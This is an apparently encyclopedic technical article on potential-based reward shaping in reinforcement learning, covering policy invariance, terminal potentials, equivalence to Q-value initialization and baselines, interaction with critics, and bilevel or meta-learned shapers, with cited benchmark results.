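# Meta-learned and bilevel-optimized reward shaping potentials

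## Reward shaping, potential functions and the two levels of learning

Reward shaping adds extra reward to a reinforcement learning task so that an agent learns the task faster. It helps most when the task's own reward comes late or rarely. A robot rewarded only after it has reached for an object, grasped it and set it down in the right place will make many useless movements before its first reward, and a designer can shorten the search by rewarding progress along the way. But the agent may learn to collect the extra reward without completing the task. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a form of extra reward that avoids this problem. They built it from a potential function, which assigns a number to each state of the task.

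For a long time people mostly wrote shaping rewards by hand, but more recent methods use an optimizer. For example, *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* (Zou, Ren and colleagues, 2019) fits one potential function to a distribution of related tasks to speed up learning on new ones. Other methods tune the shaping reward while a single agent trains on a single task. In both cases, an inner learning process trains the agent with the shaping reward, and an outer one learns what that reward should be.

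The true reward is the reward that defines the task; papers also call it the extrinsic, primary or environment reward. The shaping reward is added to it, and their sum is the shaped reward. The agent trains on the shaped reward, but its performance is still measured by the true reward. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, separates two questions: when a solution of the shaped task also solves the original one, and when the shaped task is easier to solve. Theorists have firm answers to the first question but only partial answers to the second.

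### The learning problem

Reinforcement learning usually models a task as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state s, takes an action a, and moves to a next state s′ with a probability that depends only on s and a. These probabilities are the dynamics of the task. The move earns a reward R(s, a, s′). A policy π is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and the agent's score is the discounted return:

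G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, in which a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it needs 17. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return.

Two value functions recur throughout the subject. V(s) is the agent's expected return from state s if it follows its policy. Q(s, a) is its expected return if it takes action a in s and then follows the policy. An agent with the Q-function of an optimal policy can act optimally by picking the action with the largest Q in each state.

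Q-learning estimates that function by trial and error. It keeps an estimate of Q for each state and action, and after each move it shifts Q(s, a) a little towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The second term is itself an estimate. Updating one estimate from another, without waiting for the complete return, is called bootstrapping. Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly. They sample episodes, estimate which change to the policy's parameters would raise the expected return, and make a small change in that direction. *A Brief Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) treats actor-critic methods as a hybrid of the two approaches. The critic is a learned estimate of V or Q, used in place of the noisy observed return when updating the policy. *Deep Dive into Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Biological and Robotic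 Systems* (2024) cites better data efficiency and stability as the reasons for using a critic.

All these methods learn what the task is from the rewards alone, so changing the rewards changes the critic, the policy update and potentially the behaviour at the end of training.

### A bonus that beats the task

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper, uses a small example to show how easily reward shaping can go wrong. Four states lie in a row, with a goal beyond the right-hand end. Each move between neighbouring states has a reward of −1, the move into the goal has a reward of 100, and there is no discounting. The direct route from the left-hand end takes three moves between states and then the move into the goal, for a return of 97.

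Suppose a designer adds a bonus of 3 to each of the three ordinary moves to the right. This raises the return of the direct route to 106. However, a step right now earns 2 and a step back left earns −1, so each lap of the two adds 1 to the total. The agent can always increase its return by making one more lap before reaching the goal, so no policy that heads straight for the goal is optimal any longer.

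In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent instead rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

### The potential form and why it works

The repair is to take back on the return trip whatever the outward trip paid. Give every state a number Φ(s), its potential, and let the shaping reward for a move from s to s′ be

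F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Shaping of this form is called potential-based shaping. With potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 in Klassen's row of states, the shaping still adds 3 for each step to the right, but it also subtracts 3 for each step to the left. One step out and one step back now give a total reward of −2, as they do under the true reward.

The general proof adds up the shaping rewards along a path s₀, s₁, s₂, … and discounts them as the return does:

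(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The term γΦ(s₁) enters with a plus sign in the first bracket and with a minus sign in the second. The same happens to γ²Φ(s₂) in the second and third, and so on down the line: each move pays out the potential of the state it reaches, and the next move takes it back. The sum collapses like a folding telescope, hence the name telescoping. After n steps only the two ends remain, γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If γ is below 1 and Φ stays within fixed bounds, the first of these shrinks to nothing as the path goes on, which leaves

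shaped return = true return − Φ(s₀).

The agent's actions do not affect its starting state, so this term is the same for every policy. The γ in F must equal the γ that discounts the return, because otherwise the neighbouring terms would not cancel.

The same sum can start at any state s with any first action a. Taking the average over what may happen next gives, for every policy,

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s) and V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s),

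where the dash marks the values under the shaped reward. Φ(s) contains no action, so all the actions in a state drop by the same amount. If two actions are worth 5 and 4 and the state has potential 10, they become −5 and −6, and the first is still better by 1. Klassen points out a useful consequence: because the identity covers every policy, near-optimal policies stay near-optimal too. A policy that falls short of the best shaped return by some amount falls short of the best true return by the same amount.

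As Bahrpeyma correctly states, under potential-based shaping the rest of the path cancels whatever a loop collected, and no policy can raise its total by looping. People sometimes summarise this as a loop earning nothing, which is a little too strong, because a loop of n steps from s back to s collects γⁿΦ(s) − Φ(s). With discounting, this is zero only if Φ(s) is zero, and it is positive if Φ(s) is negative.

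### Why no other form is safe in general

Ng, Harada and Russell proved that the potential form is sufficient for policy invariance, meaning that the policies optimal for the shaped reward are exactly those optimal for the true reward. They also proved that the form is necessary when nothing is known about the dynamics. As Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) explain in *Calculus on MDPs*, no other form of added reward is then guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies, because any other added reward changes them in some task.

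The reason, in outline, is that only potential-based rewards add up to the same total along every endless path from a given state. If a shaping reward lacks this form, some state has two paths with different shaping totals, say 5 and 2. In a task where the agent chooses between these paths and the true reward makes the second better by 1, the shaped reward makes the first better by 2, so an agent trained on it chooses wrongly. Jenner and colleagues compare potential shaping to a conservative force in physics, where the energy needed to move between two points does not depend on the route.

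Designers nearly always know something about the dynamics. They know, for instance, that an agent on a grid cannot jump from one corner to the other, even if they do not know where the walls are. Jenner and colleagues showed that the necessity result still holds when the designer can rule out some moves as impossible, provided that, wherever two different next states remain possible, the agent might have separate actions leading to each. Under that condition, a potential function with fixed bounds is still the only safe source of added reward.

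A shaper that knows the full dynamics has more ways to change the reward while keeping the same actions optimal. Work on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from observed behaviour, has characterized these changes because it studies which different rewards would explain the same behaviour. According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), one can pick any new value function and adjust the rewards in any way consistent with it, as long as the same actions remain optimal in each state. Using this freedom in full requires already knowing which actions are optimal, which leaves little for the agent to learn. Potential-based shaping doesn't require that knowledge, which seems to be the main reason it has remained in use for so long.

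### Where an episode ends

The proof let the path run on for ever. Most practical tasks come in episodes that stop, at a goal or after a set number of steps, and then the last term of the sum does not shrink away:

shaped return = true return + γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

The agent's actions influence which state it ends in, so the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) can change which policy is best. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two goals, each one step away from a state with potential 0. The first goal has a true reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a true reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Moving to the first goal earns a shaped reward of 1,000γ, while moving to the second earns 100 + 10γ. For any γ above 10/99, or roughly 0.1, the first goal has the higher shaped reward even though its true reward is lower.

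Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to zero in whatever state the episode ends. The shaping reward on the final move then cancels the potential left over from earlier moves, so the shaped return is again the true return minus Φ(s₀). An earlier proposal was to drop the shaping reward on the final move, but this leaves the potential of the second-to-last state in the sum. Grześ's rule also covers episodes cut short by a time limit. The state where time runs out counts as terminal for that episode, even if it keeps its ordinary potential in other episodes.

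A task that ends can be treated as an endless one whose terminal state leads back to itself forever with no true reward. In the endless version, the agent keeps collecting a shaping reward of (γ − 1)Φ(sₙ) at each idle step, and the discounted sum of these rewards is exactly −Φ(sₙ), which cancels the leftover term. Training code stops at the terminal state and omits these rewards, so the theorem for endless tasks needs a correction. Setting Φ(sₙ) to zero makes the two versions agree.

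The condition matters more when the potential is learned. Someone writing Φ by hand can set it to zero at the goal, but a neural network will generally output some other value there. As Bahrpeyma notes, nothing in the learning process guarantees a zero, so the programmer has to impose it.

### What "invariant" can mean

Papers on shaping often claim that it leaves the policy unchanged. This can mean that shaping preserves the set of optimal policies, the ranking of all policies, or the policy a learner actually reaches. An optimized shaper can preserve one of these and change another.

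Policy invariance, as Ng, Harada and Russell used it, concerns the set of optimal policies. The telescoping proof delivers more than that. It shifts the value of every policy by the same amount, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also observes, and so it keeps the whole ranking. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states the guarantee in this stronger form, and *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) adds that it holds however wrong the potential is about which states are good, provided that terminal states have potential zero. (It extends, with conditions, to potentials that change during training.)

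When a shaper knows nothing about the dynamics, preserving the set of optimal policies is equivalent to preserving the ranking of policies, because only potential shaping guarantees the former and it always guarantees the latter. The two can differ when the shaper uses knowledge of the task. For example, a one-step task might have three actions worth 3, 2 and 1, which a shaping reward changes to 3, 1 and 2. The best action is still best, but an agent that never discovers it will now settle for the action originally worth 1 instead of the one worth 2. Since agents in hard tasks seldom reach the optimum, preserving the ranking is often the more useful guarantee. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) lists exactly which changes preserve the ranking when the dynamics are fixed: potential shaping, multiplying all rewards by a positive number,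 and moving reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the action's average reward.

Theorems of this kind do not cover the policy that a learner reaches in practice. Training stops after a finite number of steps, exploration may miss whole regions of the task, and a neural network can represent only some policies. Under these limits, two potentials with identical guarantees can produce very different agents, and a badly chosen potential can produce a worse agent than no shaping. Invariance would also be undesirable here, because a shaping reward that did not change the course of learning would be pointless. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) describes the effect exactly for a simple case, proving that in tabular Q-learning, adding the shaping reward is equivalent to starting from different Q-values.

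### The learner and the shaper

The learner is the agent that trains on the shaped reward. The shaper chooses or tunes the shaping reward, and may be a gradient-based optimizer, an evolutionary search or a second agent. The outer objective is the score used to judge the shaper, most often the learner's true return after a set amount of training.

Let x stand for everything that the shaper can adjust, such as the weights of a network that computes Φ, and let Fₓ be the shaping reward that results. The general problem is then

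choose x to maximize U(π(x)), where π(x) = Learn(R + Fₓ, k).

Learn is the learner's whole training procedure, k is the number of updates it gets, π(x) is the policy it ends with, and U is the outer objective. Because the score of x depends on the outcome of another optimization, this is a bilevel optimization problem, with the shaper at the outer level and the learner at the inner one. Training involves chance, so in practice U is an average over several runs, and each evaluation of x may require a full training run of the learner.

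Theoretical work often replaces Learn with a perfect learner that returns an optimal policy for R + Fₓ. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) formulates reward shaping this way, with the true return as the outer objective. If several policies are optimal for the shaped reward, they may differ in true return, so the formulation must also specify which one the learner returns.

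If Fₓ is potential-based in this idealised problem, the optimal policies are the same for every x and all have the same true return, so the shaper has nothing to optimize. When the outer objective is the true return, tuning a potential can therefore help only through the learner's limited k, imperfect exploration and approximate critic.

Some methods use an outer objective that differs from the true return on the training tasks. In *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the learner trains with a shaped reward on one set of environments, and the shaper uses a validation score to seek a policy that also does well in others. Adding a potential would again make no difference to a perfect learner, except that it could affect which of several equally optimal policies the learner chose. To move such a learner towards policies that generalize better,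 the shaper would have to use a reward that is not potential-based and change which policies are optimal in training.

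## What changing a potential can do to a learner

Potential-based shaping does not change a task's optimal policies. This protects the learner from a badly chosen shaping reward, but it also leaves an optimizer little to improve. A learner that solves its shaped task exactly reaches the same true return under every potential, so an outer objective based on that return is flat. Its gradient is zero, and an evolutionary search gives every candidate the same score.

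A weak policy network does not remove this flatness by itself. Suppose the network can represent only a few policies, none of them optimal, and the learner always finds the best of them. Shaping shifts every policy's return by the same amount, so the same policy is best under every potential.

The outer objective is also flat at the opposite extreme, with no updates (k = 0), because the learner still has its initial policy whatever the potential. A shaper can therefore improve the objective only between these two extremes.

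A simple example is value iteration, a planning method that knows the dynamics and repeatedly recomputes each state's value from the values of the states that can follow it. Each round shrinks the largest error to at most γ times its previous size. If all the estimates start at zero, the largest initial error is the largest optimal value in the true task, but in the shaped task it is only the largest gap between Φ and the optimal value. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues, 2024) uses this to prove that a potential close to the optimal values lowers the number of rounds needed to guarantee a given accuracy. With γ = 0.9, for example, an initial error of 10 takes at most 44 rounds to fall to 0.1, and an initial error of 1 takes at most 22. After 200 rounds both errors are negligible.

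The potential has saved time without improving the final result. An outer objective that measures only performance at the end of a long run would capture almost none of this benefit, so it has to measure the learner early or average its performance over the whole run. Canonaco and colleagues also point out that in value iteration, a potential saves only computation. A reinforcement learning agent needs to learn from less experience, and whether a potential helps with that depends on how the agent learns.

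### Q-learning: the potential as a set of starting values

To prove that shaping is equivalent to a change of initial Q-values, Wiewiora compared two tabular Q-learners. One starts from a table of values Q₀(s, a) and trains on the shaped reward. The other starts from Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s) and trains on the true reward alone. After a move from s to s′ with true reward r, each learner corrects its table by a fraction of an error term. For the shaped learner the error is

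r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

The other learner's table is higher by Φ in every state, so its error is

r + γ max [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)].

Φ(s′) is the same for every action, so it can be taken outside the maximum, which makes the two expressions identical. Both tables therefore change by the same amount after every move, and the difference between them stays Φ(s) throughout training.

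This difference is the same for all actions in a state, so any rule that chooses actions by comparing their Q-values gives both learners the same probabilities. Such rules include greedy, ε-greedy (usually the action with the highest Q-value, but a random one with probability ε) and softmax, which gives actions with higher Q-values higher probabilities. Wiewiora notes that the result extends to Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning, and to other bootstrapping methods.

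The theorem assumes that both learners go through the same sequence of experiences. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls such conditions unrealistically strict, which seems too harsh for a tabular learner. At every step, both learners have the same probability of choosing any given action, and the environment responds to both in the same way, so each possible training run has the same probability for both. Two runs will differ by chance, but the learners' average true return after k updates will be the same.

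A shaper that tunes a fixed potential for such a learner is therefore choosing its initial Q-values, but with less freedom than someone who fills in the table directly. It can add only one number per state, shared by all actions, so it cannot control which action the learner tries first. Φ affects the choice in s only after the learner has tried an action there and the update has included the next state's potential. For tasks with discrete states, Wiewiora advised setting the initial Q-values and skipping the shaping. This does not work if the shaper changes Φ during training, because no single initial table reproduces the learner's updates.

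Starting values can matter a lot. *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022) gives an example in which an agent descends a binary tree with H levels, where only one leaf has a reward, which is 1. The potential is 1 on the correct path below the root and 0 elsewhere, with no discounting. The agent then earns 1 for a correct first turn, 0 for each further correct turn, and −1 when it leaves the path. An agent that always took the largest immediate reward would go straight to the rewarded leaf.

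If all Q-values start at 0, an ε-greedy learner solves the shaped task after a number of episodes proportional to H/ε. If they start at −1, it needs roughly 2^(H−2) episodes, or about 260,000 for a tree with H = 20 levels. Untried actions on the correct path then look no better than wrong turns already taken, so the agent must follow the whole path by chance. Without shaping, starting at 0 is also exponentially slow, because no estimate changes until the agent first reaches the goal.

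The explanation given there is that shaping helps through optimism, meaning starting values that make untried actions look better than failed ones, and does not make ε-greedy exploration itself more efficient. The same work also considers a reward of 1/H for every correct turn, which is not potential-based. Under this reward, a policy that follows the path one step further actually has a higher return, and ε-greedy exploration finds such improvements easily. A shaper that does not use a potential can therefore help exploration in a way that a potential cannot.

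Adding a constant to a potential can decide whether learning succeeds. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Henrik Müller and Daniel Kudenko analyse the first update to a Q-table whose entries all start at Q₀. The update raises an action's value only if the shaped reward exceeds (1 − γ)Q₀, so a helpful potential should put moves towards the goal above this threshold and other moves below it. If the potential ranks the states correctly but some shaped rewards fall on the wrong side of the threshold, adding b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every non-terminal state can correct this. It adds b to the shaped reward of every move between those states without changing their ranking.

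Müller and Kudenko tested this on a grid task, using a potential based on the exact distance to the goal and starting the Q-values at −1, 0 or 1. With a reward only at the goal, the learner reached the optimal policy within 250,000 steps only when the potential's offset matched the starting Q-value. With the other offsets its performance did not improve at all, so a shaper could have turned failure into success by tuning only the offset.

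With a reward of −1 for every step, even the matching offset had mixed results, and some runs never learned to reach the goal. The large offset made it attractive to end an episode in any state, including one where the agent ran out of time. In those runs, the agent kept returning to a state where an earlier episode had timed out.

Deep Q-networks (DQN), which store the Q-function in a neural network, were similarly sensitive to the offset. In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, offsets of zero or below sped up learning, while positive offsets kept the score near zero. In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to build up momentum to climb a hill, the agent solved the task reliably only with offsets of 0 and 1.

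### Policy gradients: the potential as a baseline

A Monte Carlo policy gradient method uses complete returns instead of bootstrapping. For each action a taken in a state s, it computes ψ(s, a), the gradient of the action's log-probability with respect to the policy's parameters, and multiplies it by the return G that followed. Its update is the sum of these products. If the terminal potential is zero, shaping replaces G with G − Φ(s).

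The added term averages to zero because the action probabilities in a state must sum to 1. Making one action more likely makes others less likely, so the average of ψ(s, a) over the policy's own choices is zero, and multiplying it by Φ(s), which is the same for every action, still gives zero. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) states as its Property 1 that potential-based shaping leaves the expected update unchanged but can increase its variance. The paper cites this as a reason to look beyond potentials and develops a bilevel method that learns a different kind of reward.

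A baseline is a number that depends only on the state and is subtracted from the return. A good baseline makes learning less noisy because the learner responds to how much better or worse an action did than expected. In a small example, a state has two equally likely actions, worth 3 and 1, and the episode ends after either one. The policy has one parameter, and ψ is +½ for the better action and −½ for the other.

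| Potential of the state | Update after the better action | Update after the worse action | Average update | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 10 | −3.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 16 |

A potential of 2, the average reward, removes the noise completely. With a potential of 10, trying the better action makes it less likely, and the learner's updates favor that action only when averaged over many samples.

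Gupta and colleagues prove that in a one-step task a positive potential raises the variance whenever Φ(s) is more than twice the reward of every action. In this example the condition requires a potential above 6, although any potential above 4 already raises the variance. They warn that the optimal value function, often recommended as a potential, can have this effect early in training, when the policy earns far less than an optimal one.

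Canonaco and colleagues prove the same equivalence between potentials and baselines but conclude that a good potential should help the learner use its data better, because good baselines are known to reduce variance. They add that a potential can come from a simplified model of the task, whereas the agent has to learn an ordinary baseline from its own experience. Whether a potential helps depends on how close Φ is to the value of the learner's current policy, so a shaper would have to track that value as the policy improves.

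Most policy gradient implementations already learn a baseline. Once the baseline fits the shaped returns, it equals V(s) − Φ(s). Subtracting it from the shaped return G − Φ(s) gives G − V(s), which does not contain the potential. Any reduction in variance from the potential therefore happens mostly before the baseline becomes accurate.

This is awkward for a shaper that differentiates through the learner's updates. For a small step size α, the main effect of an update on the true return is proportional to α and depends only on the average update, which Φ does not change. The update's variance contributes only at order α². A meta-gradient computed from a few episodes is usually nonzero because each sampled update contains Φ, but its largest part is noise that averages out.

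### Critics and bootstrapping

Actor-critic methods leave more room for the potential because they use a critic's estimates in place of part of the return. Many use generalized advantage estimation, which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, developed to estimate the advantage of an action. The advantage is Q(s, a) − V(s), or how much better the action is than the policy's usual behaviour in that state. Writing C(s) for the critic's estimate of V(s), the method computes an error for each step,

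δₜ = rₜ + γC(sₜ₊₁) − C(sₜ),

and adds up the errors with decreasing weights:

estimated advantage = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, the estimate uses one reward and relies on the critic for the rest. At λ = 1, it uses the complete return, and C(sₜ) is only a baseline. Schulman and colleagues show that shaping does not change the true advantage of any action under any policy. They also show that critic errors bias the policy update when λ is below 1 but not when λ equals 1. The potential can change the average update only through this bias.

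A small example illustrates how much is left for the shaper. From a state s₀ the agent can end the episode with nothing or move to a state x, from which the next move earns 1 and ends the episode. Let γ = 0.9, let the critic be zero everywhere, and let all potentials be zero except Φ(x) = p. The shaped reward for moving to x is then 0.9p, and the shaped reward for the final move is 1 − p. The full return for going to x is

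0.9p + 0.9(1 − p) = 0.9,

whatever p is. The generalized advantage estimate gives the final move less weight:

0.9p + 0.9λ(1 − p) = γλ + γ(1 − λ)p.

Raising p by 1 therefore raises the estimate by γ(1 − λ), which is the signal the shaper receives. With γ = 0.9, this signal is 0.9 at λ = 0, 0.045 at the common setting λ = 0.95, and 0 at λ = 1.

The signal also fades as the critic learns. The correct shaped value of x is 1 − p. Once the critic has learned this value, the error is zero on the final move and 0.9p + 0.9(1 − p) − C(s₀) = 0.9 − C(s₀) on the first move. At convergence, C(s₀) is the true value of s₀ because s₀ has no potential, so neither error depends on p, whatever the value of λ. The next table also includes a critic that has learned half the shaped value of x. The table omits C(s₀) because that term affects both actions equally.

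| λ | Signal with the critic at zero | Signal with the critic halfway | Signal with an accurate critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.045 | 0.0225 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

There is a simple reason for this pattern. With shaping, the error becomes

δₜ = rₜ + γ[Φ(sₜ₊₁) + C(sₜ₊₁)] − [Φ(sₜ) + C(sₜ)],

so the potential and the critic appear only as a sum. Adding Φ to the reward has the same immediate effect as adding Φ to the critic, much as in Wiewiora's theorem. As the critic learns, it moves towards V − Φ, and the sum moves towards V whichever potential the shaper chose.

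An optimizer can easily miss this last step by treating the critic as a constant when it differentiates. It will then still compute a signal of γ(1 − λ) after the critic has become accurate. That value is correct for the first updates after a change in p, but not once the critic has adjusted. A shaper that follows it may keep changing the potential to produce short-lived effects.

In one respect the two-step example makes the potential look too weak. On a longer path, with the critic at zero, the potentials of all later states contribute to the estimate:

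−Φ(sₜ) + γ(1 − λ)[Φ(sₜ₊₁) + γλΦ(sₜ₊₂) + (γλ)²Φ(sₜ₊₃) + …].

With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, the weight on the next state is only about 0.05, but the weights on all future states add up to 0.83. An action that raises the potential for a long time can therefore have a large effect even at this high λ, while one that raises it briefly has almost none.

The critic can also serve as the potential. Bahrpeyma describes 2025 work in which Adamczyk and colleagues used the agent's current value estimate as the potential, proved convergence for the tabular case, and reported faster training across a suite of Atari games. Bahrpeyma notes that this creates a feedback loop, because the learner updates the estimate using rewards that depend on it. He suggests two possible safeguards, which are computing the potential from a delayed copy of the network and updating the potential less often than the critic.

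### Short horizons and neural networks

The potential's influence through initial values, variance and bootstrapping is temporary, but a short horizon can make its influence permanent. If a learner counts only the next few rewards, the potential of the last state within that horizon does not cancel, and it takes the place of all later rewards. If the potential equals the optimal value function, looking one step ahead is enough to choose optimal actions.

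*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues, 2023) describes a robotics project in which Westenbroek and colleagues used reward shaping to train directly on hardware with a discount factor of zero, so the learner considered only its immediate reward. In their main case study, a cart balancing a pole, the shaping came from a value function computed in simulation. When that function was too inaccurate, they had to raise the discount factor.

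For a learner this short-sighted, the outer objective still varies with the potential after training has converged, because the potential determines which policy the learner ranks highest. But a bad potential permanently leads the learner to the wrong policy. The invariance theorem does not prevent this, because the learner's horizon is shorter than the task's.

The danger shrinks as the horizon grows. For episodes cut off after a fixed number of steps, Canonaco and colleagues derive a horizon beyond which the best policy stays best even if the potential in the last state is not zero. If rewards are between 0 and 1, potentials are between 0 and 100, γ is 0.99, and the best policy beats the second best by 1, their formula gives about 530 steps.

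The potential can also affect how easily a neural network learns. A table can store any correction to the potential exactly, but a network has limited capacity and changes its estimates for many states at once. A critic may therefore learn V − Φ easily for one potential and hardly at all for another. Wiewiora suggested that potential-based shaping might still be useful in continuous tasks for this reason, since the potential can be any function of the state, including one that the agent's own representation could not express.

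The effect can also be harmful. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) trained language models with a reward for every token, taken from a model that had learned to imitate good answers. They show that the log-probability this model assigns to a token equals a task reward plus a difference in potential, where the potential is the model's own value function. The potential shifts the returns a critic would have to predict by a different amount at every point in the text. Li and colleagues argue that these returns are hard to fit, especially if the value function is noisy. They therefore used REINFORCE, a Monte Carlo policy gradient method without a critic, for which the potential is only a baseline.

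### Comparisons of potential-based and direct shaping

In one of the clearest tests on a difficult control task, Jeon and colleagues trained a simulated MIT Humanoid robot to run at commanded speeds by controlling ten joints in its legs. The baseline reward covered speed, turning, smooth movement and mechanical limits. One version added three terms directly to this reward, for an upright body, a target height and a regular leg posture. Another version used the same terms as potentials. They trained each version ten times with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used actor-critic method, setting λ = 0.95, and compared the runs on the baseline reward alone.

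All three versions performed similarly by the end. With potential-based shaping, the learner learned slightly faster and finished slightly higher, but Jeon and colleagues call the improvement marginal. Its final scores also varied less between runs, with a variance of 0.946, compared with 1.905 for direct shaping and 2.025 for the baseline reward alone.

The larger difference appeared when Jeon and colleagues varied the weight of each shaping term from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. Large direct terms harmed performance because the robot pursued them at the expense of running. A strong reward for staying upright was especially damaging, since a running body naturally leans and sways. The potential-based versions were much less sensitive to the weights. This makes rewards easier to tune by hand, which is their main argument for using potentials. For an automatic shaper, it also means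 that the outer objective barely changes as these weights vary. They did not optimize the potentials themselves, so better-shaped ones might have helped more.

The robot was not trained with exact potential-based shaping. Jeon and colleagues found that discounting inside the shaping term made learning unstable, so they used Φ(s′) − Φ(s) while the learner kept its discount factor of 0.99. One known problem with the discounted form is that it can penalize progress. With γ = 0.99 and a potential of 10, for example, a move that raises the potential by less than about 0.1 has a negative shaping reward. But dropping the discount also gives up exact policy invariance, because

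Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′).

The robot thus received potential-based shaping together with a direct reward at 1% of the potential's strength.

The same identity helps to interpret an experiment with four-legged robots in *MAPL* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked a language model to compare recorded movements for speed, stability and smoothness, and trained a network on those comparisons to score states. The learner's only reward was the change in score from one state to the next. If the new state's score had been discounted, as in the usual potential form, every policy would have had the same return in an endless task, leaving nothing to learn. Without the discount, the identity splits the reward into a small direct reward for high scores and a potential-based term. In an endless task, this reward ranks policies exactly as the plain score would, so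 a comparison of the two rewards tests whether shaping changes learning when the goal stays the same. The rankings match only approximately for robots whose episodes end, and the two rewards also differ in scale.

Chen and colleagues made this comparison on flat ground, hills, stairs and obstacles, with five runs for each condition. With their own scoring network, using the change in score gave much faster learning and better final performance on all four terrains. With two other rewards, one written as code by a language model and one learned from single overall comparisons, it often made learning stall early or become unstable. They suggest that these rewards were poorly structured, but they did not test this separately. The results do show that the effect of the difference form depends strongly on the function inside it.

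*RECREG* (2026) reports a similar result from a smaller test, in a grid world where agents must obey safety rules while they learn. It tries two shaping schemes based on potentials. An automatically constructed potential made learning somewhat less stable and led to a suboptimal policy, while a scheme based on cycles through the task's rules improved stability and reached the optimum. With a different learning algorithm, the automatic potential led the agent to a safe policy that earned no reward, while the cycle-based scheme improved both safety and performance.

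## Potentials learned across a family of tasks

A potential helps a learner only if it roughly reflects which states are promising. An agent new to a task does not know which states these are, and a potential computed from its experience on that task adds little to what its critic already learns. Related tasks can provide additional information. For example, an agent that has solved many mazes can encode what it learned about mazes in general as a potential, then use that potential in a maze it has never seen.

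### Early work on transferred and evolved shaping

Konidaris and Barto (2006) proposed in *Autonomous shaping* that an agent should learn its own shaping reward from a sequence of tasks. The agent trains a predictor of intermediate rewards on the earlier tasks, then uses its predictions to shape the later ones. It can practise on easy tasks before attempting a hard one, and nobody has to write a shaping function by hand. In a rod-positioning task, they found a significant improvement after very little training. In *Transfer in Reinforcement Learning via Shared Features*, Konidaris, Scheidwasser and Barto (2012) later explained such transfer through the features that related tasks share, and used this explanation to distinguish sequences of tasks where transfer can help from those where it cannot.

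The best target for the predictor to learn is less obvious. Snel and Whiteson (2011), in *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, compared several targets and found that the most intuitive was not always the best. They also found that choosing the right inputs for the shaping function made it generalize better across tasks.

In *Co-evolution of shaping rewards and meta-parameters in reinforcement learning*, Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya evolved potential-based shaping rewards together with the settings of the learning algorithm. They used a genetic algorithm to tune the potential's weights for Sarsa learners in food-capture tasks, according to *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Cheng and Jin, 2023). Tuning both together makes sense because a potential's effect depends on how the learner explores and updates its estimates.

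Bai and colleagues call this kind of evolution inefficient because every generation starts its learners from scratch and loses what the previous ones learned. But if a potential is meant to help new learners, the search has to test it on new learners. This repeated training seems hard to avoid as long as the outer objective is the learner's actual progress.

### The optimal value function as a potential

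Zou and colleagues avoid this expense by deciding in advance what a good potential looks like. Their target is V*, the optimal value function, which gives the highest expected return that any policy can achieve from each state. If Q* is the Q-function of an optimal policy, then with Φ = V* the average shaped reward for taking a in s is

E[R(s, a, s′) + γV*(s′) − V*(s)] = Q*(s, a) − V*(s).

V*(s) is the largest of the Q*-values in s, so this difference is zero for an optimal action and negative for any other. The agent no longer has to wait for a distant reward to find out whether an action was a mistake.

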